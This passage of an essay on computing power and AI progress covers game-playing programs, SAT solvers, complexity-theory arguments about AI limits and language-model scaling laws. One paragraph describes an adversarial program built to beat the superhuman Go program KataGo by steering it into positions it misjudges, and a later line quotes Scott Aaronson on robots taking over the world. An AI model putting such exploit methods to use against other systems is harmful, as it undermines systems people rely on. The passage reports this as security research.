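| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points higher | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points higher | 49% |
| US temperature forecasts, three days ahead | 22 | Error 0.33°F smaller | 94% |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 points higher on a 100-point scale | 87% |
| Offshore oil exploration by BP | 33 | Success rate 43 percentage points higher | 85% |

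For weather forecasts four to seven days ahead, the line accounts for 73% to 92% of the variation, and the range over all five fields is 49% to 94%. In each field, multiplying computing power by a constant factor adds a constant amount to performance, so an exponential increase in computing power produced a linear improvement. Deep Blue's designers had used a similar figure of 200 Elo points for each tenfold increase in speed when they planned their hardware.

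In chess the pattern follows from the game tree. If pruning works nearly as well as it can, ten times the computing power buys about 1.3 more plies, which would make each ply worth about 190 points. Weather forecasting programs have no such tree. They divide the atmosphere into blocks and calculate how the blocks affect one another. Halving the width of the blocks in all three dimensions takes about eight times as much computation. That growth is polynomial, so exponential growth in computing power can make the grid exponentially finer. The European forecasting centre's blocks shrank from 210 kilometres across in 1979 to 9 kilometres in 2016. Yet the error in American three-day temperature forecasts fell only linearly, from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017. The diminishing returns must therefore arise mostly in turning finer grids into more accurate forecasts. One likely reason is that small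 errors in the measured starting conditions grow as the forecast runs forward, however fine the grid.

How poor a linear return looks also depends on the units. Elo is a logarithmic scale, and a gain of 242 points multiplies the odds of winning by about four. Measured in odds, chess programs improved as roughly the 0.6 power of computing power, which sounds much better than "linear gains from exponential input". The weather result can't be restated this way, because degrees are not a logarithmic scale.

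The last two rows of the table are much weaker evidence. Thompson and colleagues went through about 200 papers on protein folding and could extract the computing power from only five. In oil exploration, they set out to study four companies but had usable data only for BP. BP's computers became about 200,000 times more powerful between 1999 and 2020, which at 43 percentage points per tenfold increase would raise the success rate by 228 points. That figure makes sense only alongside the paper's other estimate, that with a fixed amount of computing the success rate would have fallen by 14 points every year.

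### How much of the gain was hardware?

Computing power and software both improved steadily over these decades, so a regression on computing power can count the gains from both as gains from hardware. Chess programs gained 37.6 Elo points a year while their computing power grew 38% a year, or tenfold about every seven years. Suppose better programming had added 20 points a year and faster hardware 14. Ten times the computing power would then add 100 points by itself, but because both improved together, the regression would give about 240, with just as good a fit. So the 12% of variation that the chess line leaves unexplained doesn't measure what programmers contributed, although the paper presents it that way.

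The chess measurements also mix the effects of faster hardware and more efficient software. Thompson and colleagues measured computing power in positions examined per second, and a more efficiently written program examines more positions per second on the same machine.

They had two replies to the general worry. Engineers in these fields run experiments, such as letting a one-hour weather calculation run for two hours to see whether the forecast improves. Organisations have also spent hundreds of millions of dollars on larger computers, which they would hardly have done if the computers didn't help. Both are good reasons to believe that more computing power improves results, but neither establishes that a tenfold increase adds 242 points rather than 100.

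A stricter test in the paper's appendix compares changes from one observation to the next, so that two quantities don't appear related merely because both rise over time. The gain in chess falls to 93 points per tenfold increase in computing power, with a wide margin of error, and computing power accounts for only 3% of the variation. The Go result weakens less, to 209 points and 24%. In weather forecasting, the effect remains statistically significant only for three days ahead, where it shrinks to 0.21°F. The test is arguably too harsh, since programmers may need years to exploit a new machine, but the share of variation explained in chess is still far below the earlier 88%.

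The most direct way to separate the effects of hardware and software is to hold the software fixed and vary the computing power. *Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020) did this with Stockfish 8, a modern chess program, in 10,000 simulated matches against slower copies of itself and older programs. The program was rated about 3400 on 2019 hardware. Its rating dropped to 2850, Kasparov's level, at 68 million instructions per second, slightly less than the 70 million that a 486-DX4, an ordinary desktop processor sold in 1994, could run. With better software, a home computer could have matched the world champion three years before Deep Blue did so with 480 special-purpose chess chips. Hippke didn't run the program on a 486, but limited how many positions it could search and left the memory unchanged, which probably overstates the old machine's performance a little. Hippke put the error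 in the speed estimates at under 50%, which is small compared with the 100- to 1,000-fold increase in computing power that would have been needed to match the gain from newer software.

In the same test, Stockfish 8 gained 550 points as computing speed rose from 68 million to about 100 billion instructions per second, or roughly 170 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, faster hardware would account for about 24 of the 37.6 points that chess programs gained each year, or just under two-thirds. The regression figure of 242 points per tenfold increase would imply 90%, and the stricter test's figure of 93 would imply about a third. The middle estimate deserves the most weight because it comes from a test that changed only the computing power, though it rests on one program. Hippke found that the advantage of modern software shrinks on very slow machines, so part of the improvement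 came from having good software and fast hardware together and cannot be credited to either alone.

Protein folding is a more extreme case. Rosetta@home, a volunteer computing network, tested its own program with more computation per protein but the same method. The paper's text reports improvements of 3% to 8% for each tenfold increase in computation, but the coefficients in its table are ten times smaller, between 0.3 and 0.8 points on the 100-point scale. The line through the five published programs rises 6.7 points for the same increase. Two of those programs are AlphaFold and AlphaFold 2, for which DeepMind changed the method by training neural networks on proteins with known structures. Most of the slope probably reflects that change, though the new method also needed far more computation.

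The two most important advances in Go also combined new methods with more computing power, so regression cannot be used to determine which mattered more. In 2008 the developers of the program MoGo combined a new search method with time on supercomputers. In 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, using learned guidance for its search and, by a rough estimate from Thompson and colleagues, 7,500 times the computing power of Deep Blue.

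Computing power was a large cause of progress in chess and probably in weather forecasting, where better measurements, including those from satellites, also helped. The paper's percentages are too high if read as the contribution of hardware alone. Its description of computing power partly allows for this by including the changes in algorithms needed to use it.

### Why linear progress was enough to beat Kasparov

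No chess program has searched the whole game tree. To beat a champion, a program only has to make fewer serious mistakes than the champion, and looking further ahead prevents some of its mistakes even when its scores for the positions where the search stops are crude guesses.

The champion also stayed about as good as before. Hippke's chart shows the ratings of Kasparov and later Carlsen hovering around 2800 while the programs climbed past them. The gap between a beginner's rating of 800 and Kasparov's 2850 is 2,050 points. At 242 points per tenfold increase in computing power, closing it takes about 300 million times as much computing power, or 28 doublings, and fewer if the software also improves. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) estimates that programs took about 49 years to cross this range. Deep Thought, a forerunner of Deep Blue, had already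 achieved a rating above 2650 over 25 consecutive games in 1988, according to *IBM's Deep Blue chess grandmaster chips* (Hsu, 1999). Slow, steady gains will reach a fixed target if computing power keeps growing for long enough, as it did in chess. Human players may have improved a little by studying with the programs, as AI Impacts points out, but by far less than 38 points a year.

Weather forecasting has no equivalent of beating a human champion. Each tenfold increase in computing power makes the three-day forecast a third of a degree more accurate, so a one-degree improvement takes a thousand times the computing power. The US weather agency's computing power grew about 51% a year, and at that rate it would increase a thousandfold in 17 years. Every further degree would take another 17 years, as long as the agency kept up that growth and accuracy kept improving at the same rate per tenfold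 increase.

### Superhuman play and solved games

Beating every human is much easier than playing perfectly. Game theorists call a game weakly solved when they know the result of perfect play from the opening position and a strategy that achieves it. A game is strongly solved when they know the result from every position that can arise.

| Game | Possible positions | Program surpasses the best humans | Solved? |
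|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 5 × 10²⁰ | By 1996 | Weakly, in 2007 |
| Othello | About 10²⁸ | 1997 | Weakly, claimed in 2023 |
| Chess | About 5 × 10⁴⁴ | 1997 | No |
| Go | About 10¹⁷⁰ | 2016 | No |

Programs surpassed the best humans at all four games within a span of about twenty years, although Go has roughly 10¹²⁵ times as many positions as chess. The number of positions matters far more for solving a game than for beating the best human players.

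Jonathan Schaeffer's group at the University of Alberta began work on checkers in 1989. Its program Chinook was much stronger than any human by 1996, but proving that perfect play leads to a draw took another eleven years. The group worked backwards from finished games to compute the correct result for all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces. It then searched forwards from the opening until each line of play reached that database, which happens quickly because the rules force players to capture. The forward search took roughly 10¹⁴ steps. The group estimated that alpha-beta search alone would have needed 10²¹ steps, even under unrealistically favourable assumptions. Faster hardware also helped. The eight-piece database, finished by 1996, had taken seven years to compute, but the group recomputed it in a month in 2001.

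*Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) reported that perfect play in Othello also leads to a draw. Takizawa reduced the problem to 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares and solved them with a modified version of Edax, an existing Othello program. The search covered about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions, which would take a single 3 GHz processor core about 1,300 years at his reported speed. When Lance Fortnow discussed the result in *Othello. Solved* (2023), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, nobody had yet refereed or independently verified it. In the forum thread *Othello is solved (weakly)* (2023), one user doubted whether the modified search was still rigorous enough for a proof. Richard Delorme, who wrote Edax, read the changed code and approved it. His review supports the method but does not replicate the calculation.

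A strong solution would take far more computation. For Othello on a six-by-six board, *Semi-Strongly solved* (2024) gives 1.3 billion positions for a weak solution and more than 4.4 trillion for a strong one. The second count stops halfway through the game because the researchers ran out of storage.

Chess remains unsolved. Bremermann ruled out an exhaustive search by counting sequences of moves. But many sequences lead to the same position, and programs avoid repeating work by storing positions they have already searched. In *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44*, Tromp (2025) drew two million positions at random from a set of 8.7 × 10⁴⁵ that includes every legal one, and found that about 5.5% were legal. The resulting estimate of 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions is far below Bremermann's bound of 10⁹³ bits for an Earth-sized computer, so that bound doesn't rule out solving chess.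 Go's 10¹⁷⁰ positions are too many even to list within that bound.

Chess has about 5 × 10¹⁶ times as many positions as Othello. If the search needed to solve a game grows in proportion to its number of positions, solving chess would take roughly 55 doublings of computing power beyond what Takizawa used for Othello, or about 110 years at one doubling every two years. If the search grows only as the square root, it would take roughly 28 doublings, or about 55 years. Between checkers and Othello, the number of positions rose 20-million-fold and the search about 15,000-fold, which is closer to the square root. But two games are limited evidence, and both move toward an end as captures clear the checkers board and discs fill the Othello one, whereas chess players can move the same pieces back and forth for many moves. Takizawa expected that solving chess might require theoretical breakthroughs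 as well as faster computers.

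## How programs avoid searching everything, and what proofs of hardness show

Successful search programs, like the one that solved checkers, nearly always examine only a tiny fraction of the possibilities. Alpha-beta pruning is one way to skip the rest. Other programs split the problem into parts, record why earlier attempts failed, or learn from experience where good answers tend to be. Search programs often succeed on problems that mathematicians have proved hard.

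### Splitting the problem

In the 1976 essay where he claimed that AI already had brute-force solutions, Moravec also described a way to reduce the computation brute force requires. The number of possibilities to examine when searching for the best assembly of parts usually grows exponentially with the number of parts. A designer can work in stages, designing small subassemblies first and then combining them. The effort then grows exponentially with the size of each stage but only linearly with the number of stages.

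A machine with 30 parts and ten options for each part has 10³⁰ possible designs. If the parts form six independent groups of five, each group has only 10⁵ designs, and searching the groups separately takes 600,000 trials in all. A machine with 60 parts, grouped the same way, takes 1.2 million. The work now grows in proportion to the number of parts, so a designer whose compute doubles every two years can double the number of parts in the same time.

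This works only if the designer can judge each group separately. If a lock has 30 dials and opens only when all of them are right, a thief can't tell when the first five are correct and may have to try 10³⁰ combinations. Six separate locks with five dials each take at most 600,000 tries.

Many real problems fall between the two, because the groups affect one another through a few shared choices. If all six groups must run on the same one of ten voltages, the designer can repeat the six searches for each voltage, which takes 6 million trials. Each further shared choice with ten options multiplies the work by ten. The search therefore grows exponentially with the number of shared choices, however many parts there are. With about 24 shared choices, it is as large as the original search.

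Moravec mentioned two drawbacks of splitting a problem into stages. The first is the extra work of planning how the stages fit together. He called this work small, but it grows exponentially with the number of stages. If each stage can fit into the whole in two ways, six stages allow 64 plans, but thirty stages of one part each allow over a billion, so splitting a problem as finely as possible can be a mistake. He also expected the result to be less efficient and use more parts than an optimal design, which matters little to someone who just needs a working machine.

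### Learning from dead ends

If the trend that Dasgupta and his co-authors described has held, brute force can now solve a satisfiability formula with about 58 true-or-false variables in an hour. Yet *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an online essay on what complexity theory implies for AI, mentions planning problems that translate into formulas with millions of variables. Programs called SAT solvers routinely solve formulas this large in fields such as computer security and theorem proving.

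A SAT solver takes the formula as a list of clauses, each a set of conditions of which at least one must hold. The solver guesses a value for one variable and works out what follows. If the guess violates all but one of the conditions in a clause, the remaining condition must hold, which may settle further variables. When nothing more follows, the solver guesses again. It usually reaches a contradiction eventually and has to undo some of its guesses.

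When a simple search program reaches a contradiction, it undoes its latest guess and carries on. GRASP, a 1996 solver by João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah, also worked out which guesses had caused the contradiction. Suppose a formula contains the clauses "not A, or not B, or C" and "not A, or not B, or not C". The solver guesses that A is true, makes twenty guesses about unrelated variables, and then guesses that B is true. The first clause now requires C to be true, and the second requires it to be false. The solver traces the contradiction back to A and B alone, so it adds a new clause, "not A, or not B". It then jumps back over the twenty unrelated guesses and sets B to false. Without the new clause, it might run into the same contradiction once for every setting of those twenty variables, about a million times.

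This technique is called clause learning, and most leading solvers since then have used it. It helps most when contradictions involve few variables, as they tend to in formulas that describe chips or software, because each component connects to only a few others. Researchers still can't fully explain why solvers do so well on industrial formulas.

In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a solver to settle whether whole numbers can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers a, b and c with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. There are about 10²³⁵⁵ ways to colour that many numbers, far more than Bremermann's Earth-sized computer could try. Heule and his colleagues split the problem into about a million cases and solved them with clause learning in roughly two days on 800 processor cores.

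Some much smaller formulas are still too hard for these solvers. One example states that thirteen pigeons can fit into twelve holes with no two in the same hole. It needs only 156 variables, one for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole, and is obviously false. But a solver that relies on clause learning struggles at about this size, and each additional hole makes the problem much harder. The clauses it learns add up to a proof in a simple logical system called resolution, and Armin Haken showed in 1985 that resolution proofs of this fact grow exponentially with the number of holes. A solver that can also reason by counting handles these formulas easily, so the exponential growth comes from the method, and the number of variables alone doesn't predict the difficulty.

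### Learning where to look

A clause-learning solver starts each new formula without having learned from similar ones, whereas AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat Lee Sedol at Go in 2016, was trained extensively beforehand. One of its neural networks was trained on about 30 million positions to predict the moves of strong human players. Another was trained on games the program had played against itself to estimate who would win from a given position. The first network directed the search towards a few promising moves, and the second reduced the need to follow them to the end of the game.

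AlphaZero, its successor, learned without any human games. It started from the rules and played against itself, and a single network learned both to propose moves and to estimate the winner. During a search, AlphaZero repeatedly works its way down the tree of possible moves. At each position it follows the move with the highest value of

Q + cP√N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average result the search has found for the move so far, P is the probability the network assigned to it, N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of times the search has tried this move, and c sets how much weight P gets. Suppose the network gives one move a probability of 40% and another 1%. If Q is the same for both, the search tries the first move 39 times before the second becomes as attractive. The search never permanently excludes a move, so it can recover from a bad proposal if it has enough time.

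This lowers the base of the exponential. If the search concentrates on three moves per position instead of chess's 35, looking one ply deeper takes 1.6 doublings of compute instead of 5.1. The work still multiplies with each ply. The program can also now overlook a good move, which alpha-beta pruning never does within the depth it searches.

In 2018, DeepMind published the results of a 1,000-game chess match between AlphaZero and Stockfish, in which AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6. AlphaZero examined about a thousandth as many positions per second as Stockfish (60,000 against 60 million), but used far more computation on each one. It ran on four of Google's TPUs, chips designed for neural networks, each of which could do up to 92 trillion operations per second. That allows up to about 6 billion operations per position. Stockfish ran on 44 ordinary processor cores, and if each did 3 billion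 cycles per second, it used about 2,200 cycles per position.

AlphaZero had also trained for nine hours before the match, with 5,000 TPUs generating the practice games, which comes to at most 1.5 × 10²² operations. The four TPUs it played on would have needed about fifteen months to do as much. Learned guidance thus replaced much of the brute force in each game with brute force in training, which has to happen only once for all later games.

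DeepMind's AlphaProof applies the design to theorem proving, where Lighthill thought the combinatorial explosion had done the most damage. It writes proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. A network proposes the next steps and estimates how promising each unfinished proof is, and a tree search explores the proposals. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and a companion program for geometry solved a fourth, enough for a silver medallist's score. People first translated the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas the human contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours.

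AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in 2025, searches for programs. A language model proposes changes to an existing program, and an evaluator runs and scores each new version. The best versions go into a pool, which supplies the model's next starting points. The pool replaces the search tree, and the measured score replaces the network's estimate. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49. This was a real discovery, since mathematicians had been trying to improve on 49 in this setting for half a century, but it hardly changes how the work scales. For large matrices, repeated use of the new method lowers the growth of the work from about n^2.807 to n^2.792. If compute doubles every two years, the size of the largest matrix a laboratory can multiply in a fixed time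 doubles about every 5.6 years with either method, and the new one shortens that period by about eleven days.

Both systems depend on a verifier, a procedure that can reliably determine whether a proposed answer is correct, or at least how good it is. Simply drawing many answers from a language model and keeping one that passes also depends on a verifier.

In June 2026, Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* referred to recent advances in proofs that AI had created or helped with, and asked whether AI might settle P versus NP, the main open question of complexity theory. Silicon Reckoner's *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)* is more sceptical, arguing that resolving recognised open questions is inherently difficult. There is good reason to expect this, since a question usually stays open because the people who tried the obvious approaches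 failed. Open questions are therefore likely to be harder than the problems a program trained on.

Learned guidance can also fail on unusual inputs. In 2022 a group that included Tony Wang and Adam Gleave trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program with a design like AlphaZero's that is superhuman in ordinary play. Later versions of the attacking program beat KataGo in more than 97% of games by steering it into unusual positions that it misjudged. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the group and a strong amateur player, then learned the strategy and won 14 of 15 games against another program of the same kind as KataGo.

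### Walsh's argument from complexity

Complexity theorists classify problems by their hardest inputs. P is the class of problems that some method can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. A completed sudoku is easy to check, for example, but solving one seems to take trial and error. According to Quanta Magazine (2023), if P and NP were the same, some algorithm would make it trivial to solve enormous sudokus, optimise global shipping routes, break the best encryption and automate mathematical proofs. Most computer scientists believe the classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

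A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would give a polynomial-time method for every problem in NP. NP-hard problems that are themselves in NP, such as satisfiability, are called NP-complete. A polynomial-time method has to meet its time bound on every input, so a problem can be NP-hard even if most inputs are easy.

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, used complexity theory in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) to argue against a runaway growth of machine intelligence. He expected machines to become superhuman within 30 or 40 years, but he thought that even exponential improvements could not overcome computational complexity. He wrote that exponentially growing performance is inadequate for algorithms whose work grows faster than exponentially, and that no growth in performance makes an undecidable problem decidable.

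When the work needed to solve a problem grows exponentially with its size, exponential growth in computing power adds only a fixed amount to the solvable size each year. But Walsh conceded that much of complexity theory concerns the worst case, while much of AI uses heuristics to solve in practice what is intractable in the worst case. The travelling salesman problem shows how much this difference matters. A supercomputer that tried every order could manage only 22 cities in an hour. Yet according to *Complexity no Bar to AI*, researchers have found the shortest tour for an instance with 85,900 cities. For a world tour of 1,904,711 cities, they had by 2007 found a route within 0.0474% of the shortest.

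Walsh answered his own concession by arguing that heuristics also have fundamental limits, and that even a superhuman intelligence could not solve some classes of problem well, or even approximately. There are theorems of this kind. For example, if the distances between cities can be any numbers, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a tour within any fixed multiple of the shortest, unless P equals NP. But these theorems also describe the worst case. When the distances come from a real map, simple methods guarantee a tour at most 50% longer than the shortest, and practical methods usually do far better.

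Hard cases exist, even among small instances. Stefan Hougardy and Xianghui Zhong of the University of Bonn constructed instances with 200 points in the plane that took Concorde, the program that had solved the 85,900-city instance, several days to solve. Concorde solved an ordinary 200-point instance in less than a millionth of that time.

Neural networks are another example, discussed in *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026). Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest published a theorem in 1992 showing that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network with just two hidden units and one output unit can correctly classify every example in a labelled list. Engineers can still train networks with billions of adjustable weights because they don't meet Blum and Rivest's worst-case examples, they accept some errors, and they can use a larger network when a small one is hard to train. *The Mathematics of AI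 Winters* observes that the theorem does show that the existence of good weights gives no general reason to expect a training procedure to find them.

The writer Ramez Naam applied the complexity argument to designing intelligence. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes his example, in which the work of designing a mind grows as the square of its intelligence. Naam calculated that an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. This appears to be a mistake, because the figure would be right only if a team with intelligence 1 could build no more than its equal, and this team has already built an AI with intelligence 2. Building that AI took four units of work. The AI can do eight units in the same time, enough to design a successor with intelligence √8, or about 2.83. The following generations reach 3.36 and 3.67, approaching 4 without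 exceeding it.

Naam's broader conclusion therefore holds despite his arithmetic, as long as computing power stays fixed. *Complexity no Bar to AI* objects that computing power would grow. If it doubles with each generation, the same assumptions give intelligences of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, with no limit. If the design work grows exponentially instead, the doubling adds only a roughly fixed amount of intelligence per generation. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth, or whether intelligence is a quantity that can double.

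### A claimed proof that human-like AI is out of reach

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) use complexity theory much more boldly in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They claim to prove that learning from data is an intractable way to create artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with human-like or human-level cognition. ScienceBlog quotes co-author Olivia Guest as saying that there will never be enough computing power to create AGI this way.

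The proof imagines an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, with every advantage. She can draw as many error-free examples of human behaviour as she has time to process, each of which pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. She can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She also knows that an algorithm that generates the behaviour exists. Her task is to find a program, no longer than a fixed length K, that satisfies

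Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

When the program A meets a random situation s, it must be more likely to pick one of the behaviours people might show there, Bₛ, than a random choice from all possible behaviours, B, would be. If 10 behaviours out of 1,000 are suitable, random choice succeeds 1% of the time, and the program must beat that by a margin ε(n). This margin may shrink as n, the number of bits needed to describe a situation, grows, but no faster than one over some fixed power of n. The engineer's probability of finding such a program may also shrink within the same kind of limit, so she may fail most of the time.

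Van Rooij and colleagues then link this task to an artificial problem that Shuichi Hirahara showed to be intractable in 2022. Someone is given examples with yes-or-no labels and a promise that either some short, efficient program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. They must work out which is true. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could run it on these examples several times and test the resulting programs on fresh ones. A program that did better than chance would show that the first case holds, and repeated failure would point to the second. That would solve Hirahara's problem quickly, so, on standard assumptions about NP, no fast learning method exists.

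Van Rooij and colleagues argue from this that any AI engineers build in the near future will be a "decoy", wrong in exponentially many situations however impressive it looks. They also reject Moravec's proposal to model separate mental capacities and then join them, because if both steps were tractable, engineers would have a tractable method for the whole, which the theorem rules out.

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024) points out a gap between the theorem and the claim. The informal argument concerns examples of human behaviour, but the proof requires a method that can learn from any source of examples that a computer can generate efficiently. Hirahara's artificial examples are unrelated to anything people do. A method could learn human behaviour well but fail on these examples, in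 which case the proof would not apply to it.

Guerzhoy tested the reasoning on other tasks. The proof uses no property of human behaviour, so one could replace "AGI" with "recognising the images in ImageNet", a standard collection of photographs, and prove that intractable too, even though neural networks have classified those images well since 2012. Guerzhoy's other example is learning to tell whether an image's average brightness is above or below a fixed level. The same substitution would prove this task intractable, although it is easy for images of any size. The brightness example therefore avoids an objection that a defender might raise about ImageNet, that its pictures have a fixed size whereas the theorem concerns what happens as situations become more complex.

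Real data has structure that the proof leaves out. Human chess moves obey the rules of chess, for instance, and natural images have parts within parts. Learning methods exploit this structure. For example, engineers design networks that detect the same patterns anywhere in a picture. To repair the proof, somebody would have to define human-like behaviour precisely and show that its particular structure makes it hard to learn.

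Van Rooij and colleagues note that people, aided by pen and paper, can in principle compute anything computable. If so, some human behaviour might be as hard to learn as Hirahara's examples. For example, a person could encrypt messages by hand with a secret key, and no learner could predict the output. Guerzhoy replies that such cases are unnatural, that including people's intermediate steps in the data might make learning easier, and that it is far from obvious that people carry out arbitrary algorithms. The first point seems decisive for the encrypted messages, because another person couldn't predict them either and wouldn't be considered less than human for failing.

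Dr. Ingenia's task is easier than a real engineer's in some ways and harder in another. She has perfect data and a low standard of success, which is why van Rooij and colleagues present their theorem as a lower bound on the difficulty real engineers face. But her method must also cope with sources of data that no real engineer will ever meet, so the theorem doesn't establish that bound.

Guerzhoy's criticism appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the original paper. Guerzhoy restated it in a workshop paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), and added a less convincing argument. Physical processes on Earth have produced creatures that use language. Guerzhoy reasoned that if producing them is an intractable problem, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here, and that doubting that P and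 NP differ seems more sensible. But intractability describes how work grows as inputs get larger without limit, so it doesn't apply to a single outcome. Producing language users may have been one of the easy cases, or a hard one for which there was enough time.

Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved that learning human behaviour is intractable, not that it is tractable. The success of systems trained on human text can't settle the question, because van Rooij and colleagues predict that impressive AIs will deviate widely from human behaviour under rigorous testing. Their prediction could still be right, but the tests would have to support it, because the theorem doesn't.

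### Hard for which inputs?

If P and NP differ, every polynomial-time method for an NP-hard problem fails on some inputs, however fast the computer. No program could then solve every formula or delivery-routing problem both quickly and exactly. A proof that a problem is NP-hard doesn't identify the inputs on which a particular method fails, or show how common they are among the problems people need to solve.

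The limit matters even less for comparisons between machines and people. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, who notes that robots could take over the world without solving arbitrary NP problems quickly. They would only need heuristics that are better than ours, even if imperfect. Users can also change the problem, for example by painting lines on a warehouse floor for a robot with poor vision to follow.

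*Respect the P v NP Problem* describes the result as getting most of the good implications of P = NP while cryptographic codes remain unbreakable. Codes are an exception because cryptographers choose problems that are hard. They need almost every randomly chosen key to be hard to find, and a proof that P and NP differ would not guarantee this, since it could hold with only some hard cases. They also design ciphers so that a partly correct key gives no clue to the rest, as with the lock with 30 dials, which means that splitting the search or using learned guidance doesn't help. Against a well-designed cipher, an attacker has to try the keys one by one, and each extra bit in the key doubles the number to try. If attackers' computing power doubles every two years, defenders can cancel the gain by adding one bit to the key every two years.

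## Training on more computation: scaling laws

AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, fits a pattern that Richard Sutton described in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), argued that the most effective methods in 70 years of AI research had been general ones that make use of computation. Researchers tend to work as if their compute will stay fixed, which would make adding human knowledge one of the few ways to improve a program. But the cost of computation falls exponentially, so massively more compute becomes available in slightly more time than a typical project takes, and simpler methods that can use it then perform better.

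Sutton used chess as an example, recalling that most computer-chess researchers had relied on human understanding of the game and were dismayed when a machine based on deep search beat Kasparov. Michael Nielsen's notes on the essay describe the winning methods as those that use "brute force computation, notably search and learning". The essay's lesson is about which methods gain most from growing compute. It doesn't imply that methods stop mattering. Better software probably accounted for about a third of the improvement in chess.

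Sutton has doubts about large language models, which learn to predict text and look like the lesson's greatest success. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he granted that they use massive computation but said they also build in a lot of human knowledge, because people wrote the text. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Laboratories have since used much more reinforcement learning to train language models, so the two approaches are no longer cleanly separate.

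### In what sense training is brute force

A neural network contains adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. To train a language model, a laboratory gives it a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). A procedure called gradient descent then adjusts the weights to make the model assign a little more probability to the token that actually came next. The laboratory repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens.

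Each token takes about six operations per weight in training, so training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 model with 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, which took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Trying every possible setting of its weights would be hopeless, because even if each weight could take only two values, the number of settings would have more than 50 billion digits. Gradient descent avoids this search because a small improvement in the weights produces a small, measurable fall in the error, whereas a thief turning the 30 dials of a lock can't tell whether he is getting closer.

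Training is brute force only in a loose sense. Programmers supply very little knowledge of grammar, physics or law, and the model learns the rest through simple arithmetic repeated on an enormous scale. Counting combinations doesn't show how much more arithmetic a better model needs, so researchers train many models and measure their errors.

### How error falls with compute

The usual measure of error, called the loss, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. An error of 6 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 400, and an error of 3 to about 1 in 20. In *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, the basic scaling law is

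L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

Here C is the compute used in training, and A and α are positive numbers fitted to the measurements. L∞ is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict with certainty how a writer will continue. The slope differs between experiments, so the book treats the law as a local description of the data rather than a universal theorem.

Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI made these laws famous in 2020. They fitted a curve with no floor and found an exponent of 0.05 for compute, so halving the error takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute. According to *Trends in AI*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, a millionfold increase takes 8.6 years. Cutting the error by 10% takes about eight times the compute,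 or 16 months of growth. Falling prices, which Sutton emphasised, would take far longer to halve the error. Epoch AI estimates that the performance of AI chips per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023, and at that rate a laboratory with a constant budget would need 35 years.

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind included a floor, E, and separated the effects of model size and data:

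L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Hoffmann's group concluded that laboratories were building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. Hoffmann's group recommended about twenty and trained a model called Chinchilla at that ratio. Kaplan's group had advised spending most additional compute on larger models, whereas Hoffmann's advised increasing model size and data in equal proportion. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) reproduced this disagreement with small models and could explain it by whether researchers count the parameters in the table that turns tokens into numbers.

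The floor matters much more for how fast error can fall. Barkeshli and colleagues warn that leaving it out can make an exponent look less than half its true size. Hoffmann's group estimated the floor at about 1.7. With that floor, a model whose total error is 2.0 can reduce it by only about 0.3, so no amount of compute will halve the total.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the error above the floor falls in inverse proportion to the sixth root of compute (C). In their account, the error due to limited data (D) falls as D^(−1/3), and the error due to limited model size (N) falls as N^(−1/3). A laboratory that divides its compute optimally increases both N and D as the square root of C, so both errors fall as C^(−1/6). They found that this agreed well with published results from the Chinchilla experiments and the Farseer family of models.

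| | Total error, exponent 0.05 | Error above the floor, exponent 1/6 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed for a 10% cut | 8.2 times as much | 1.9 times as much |
| Compute needed to halve it | About a million times as much | 64 times as much |
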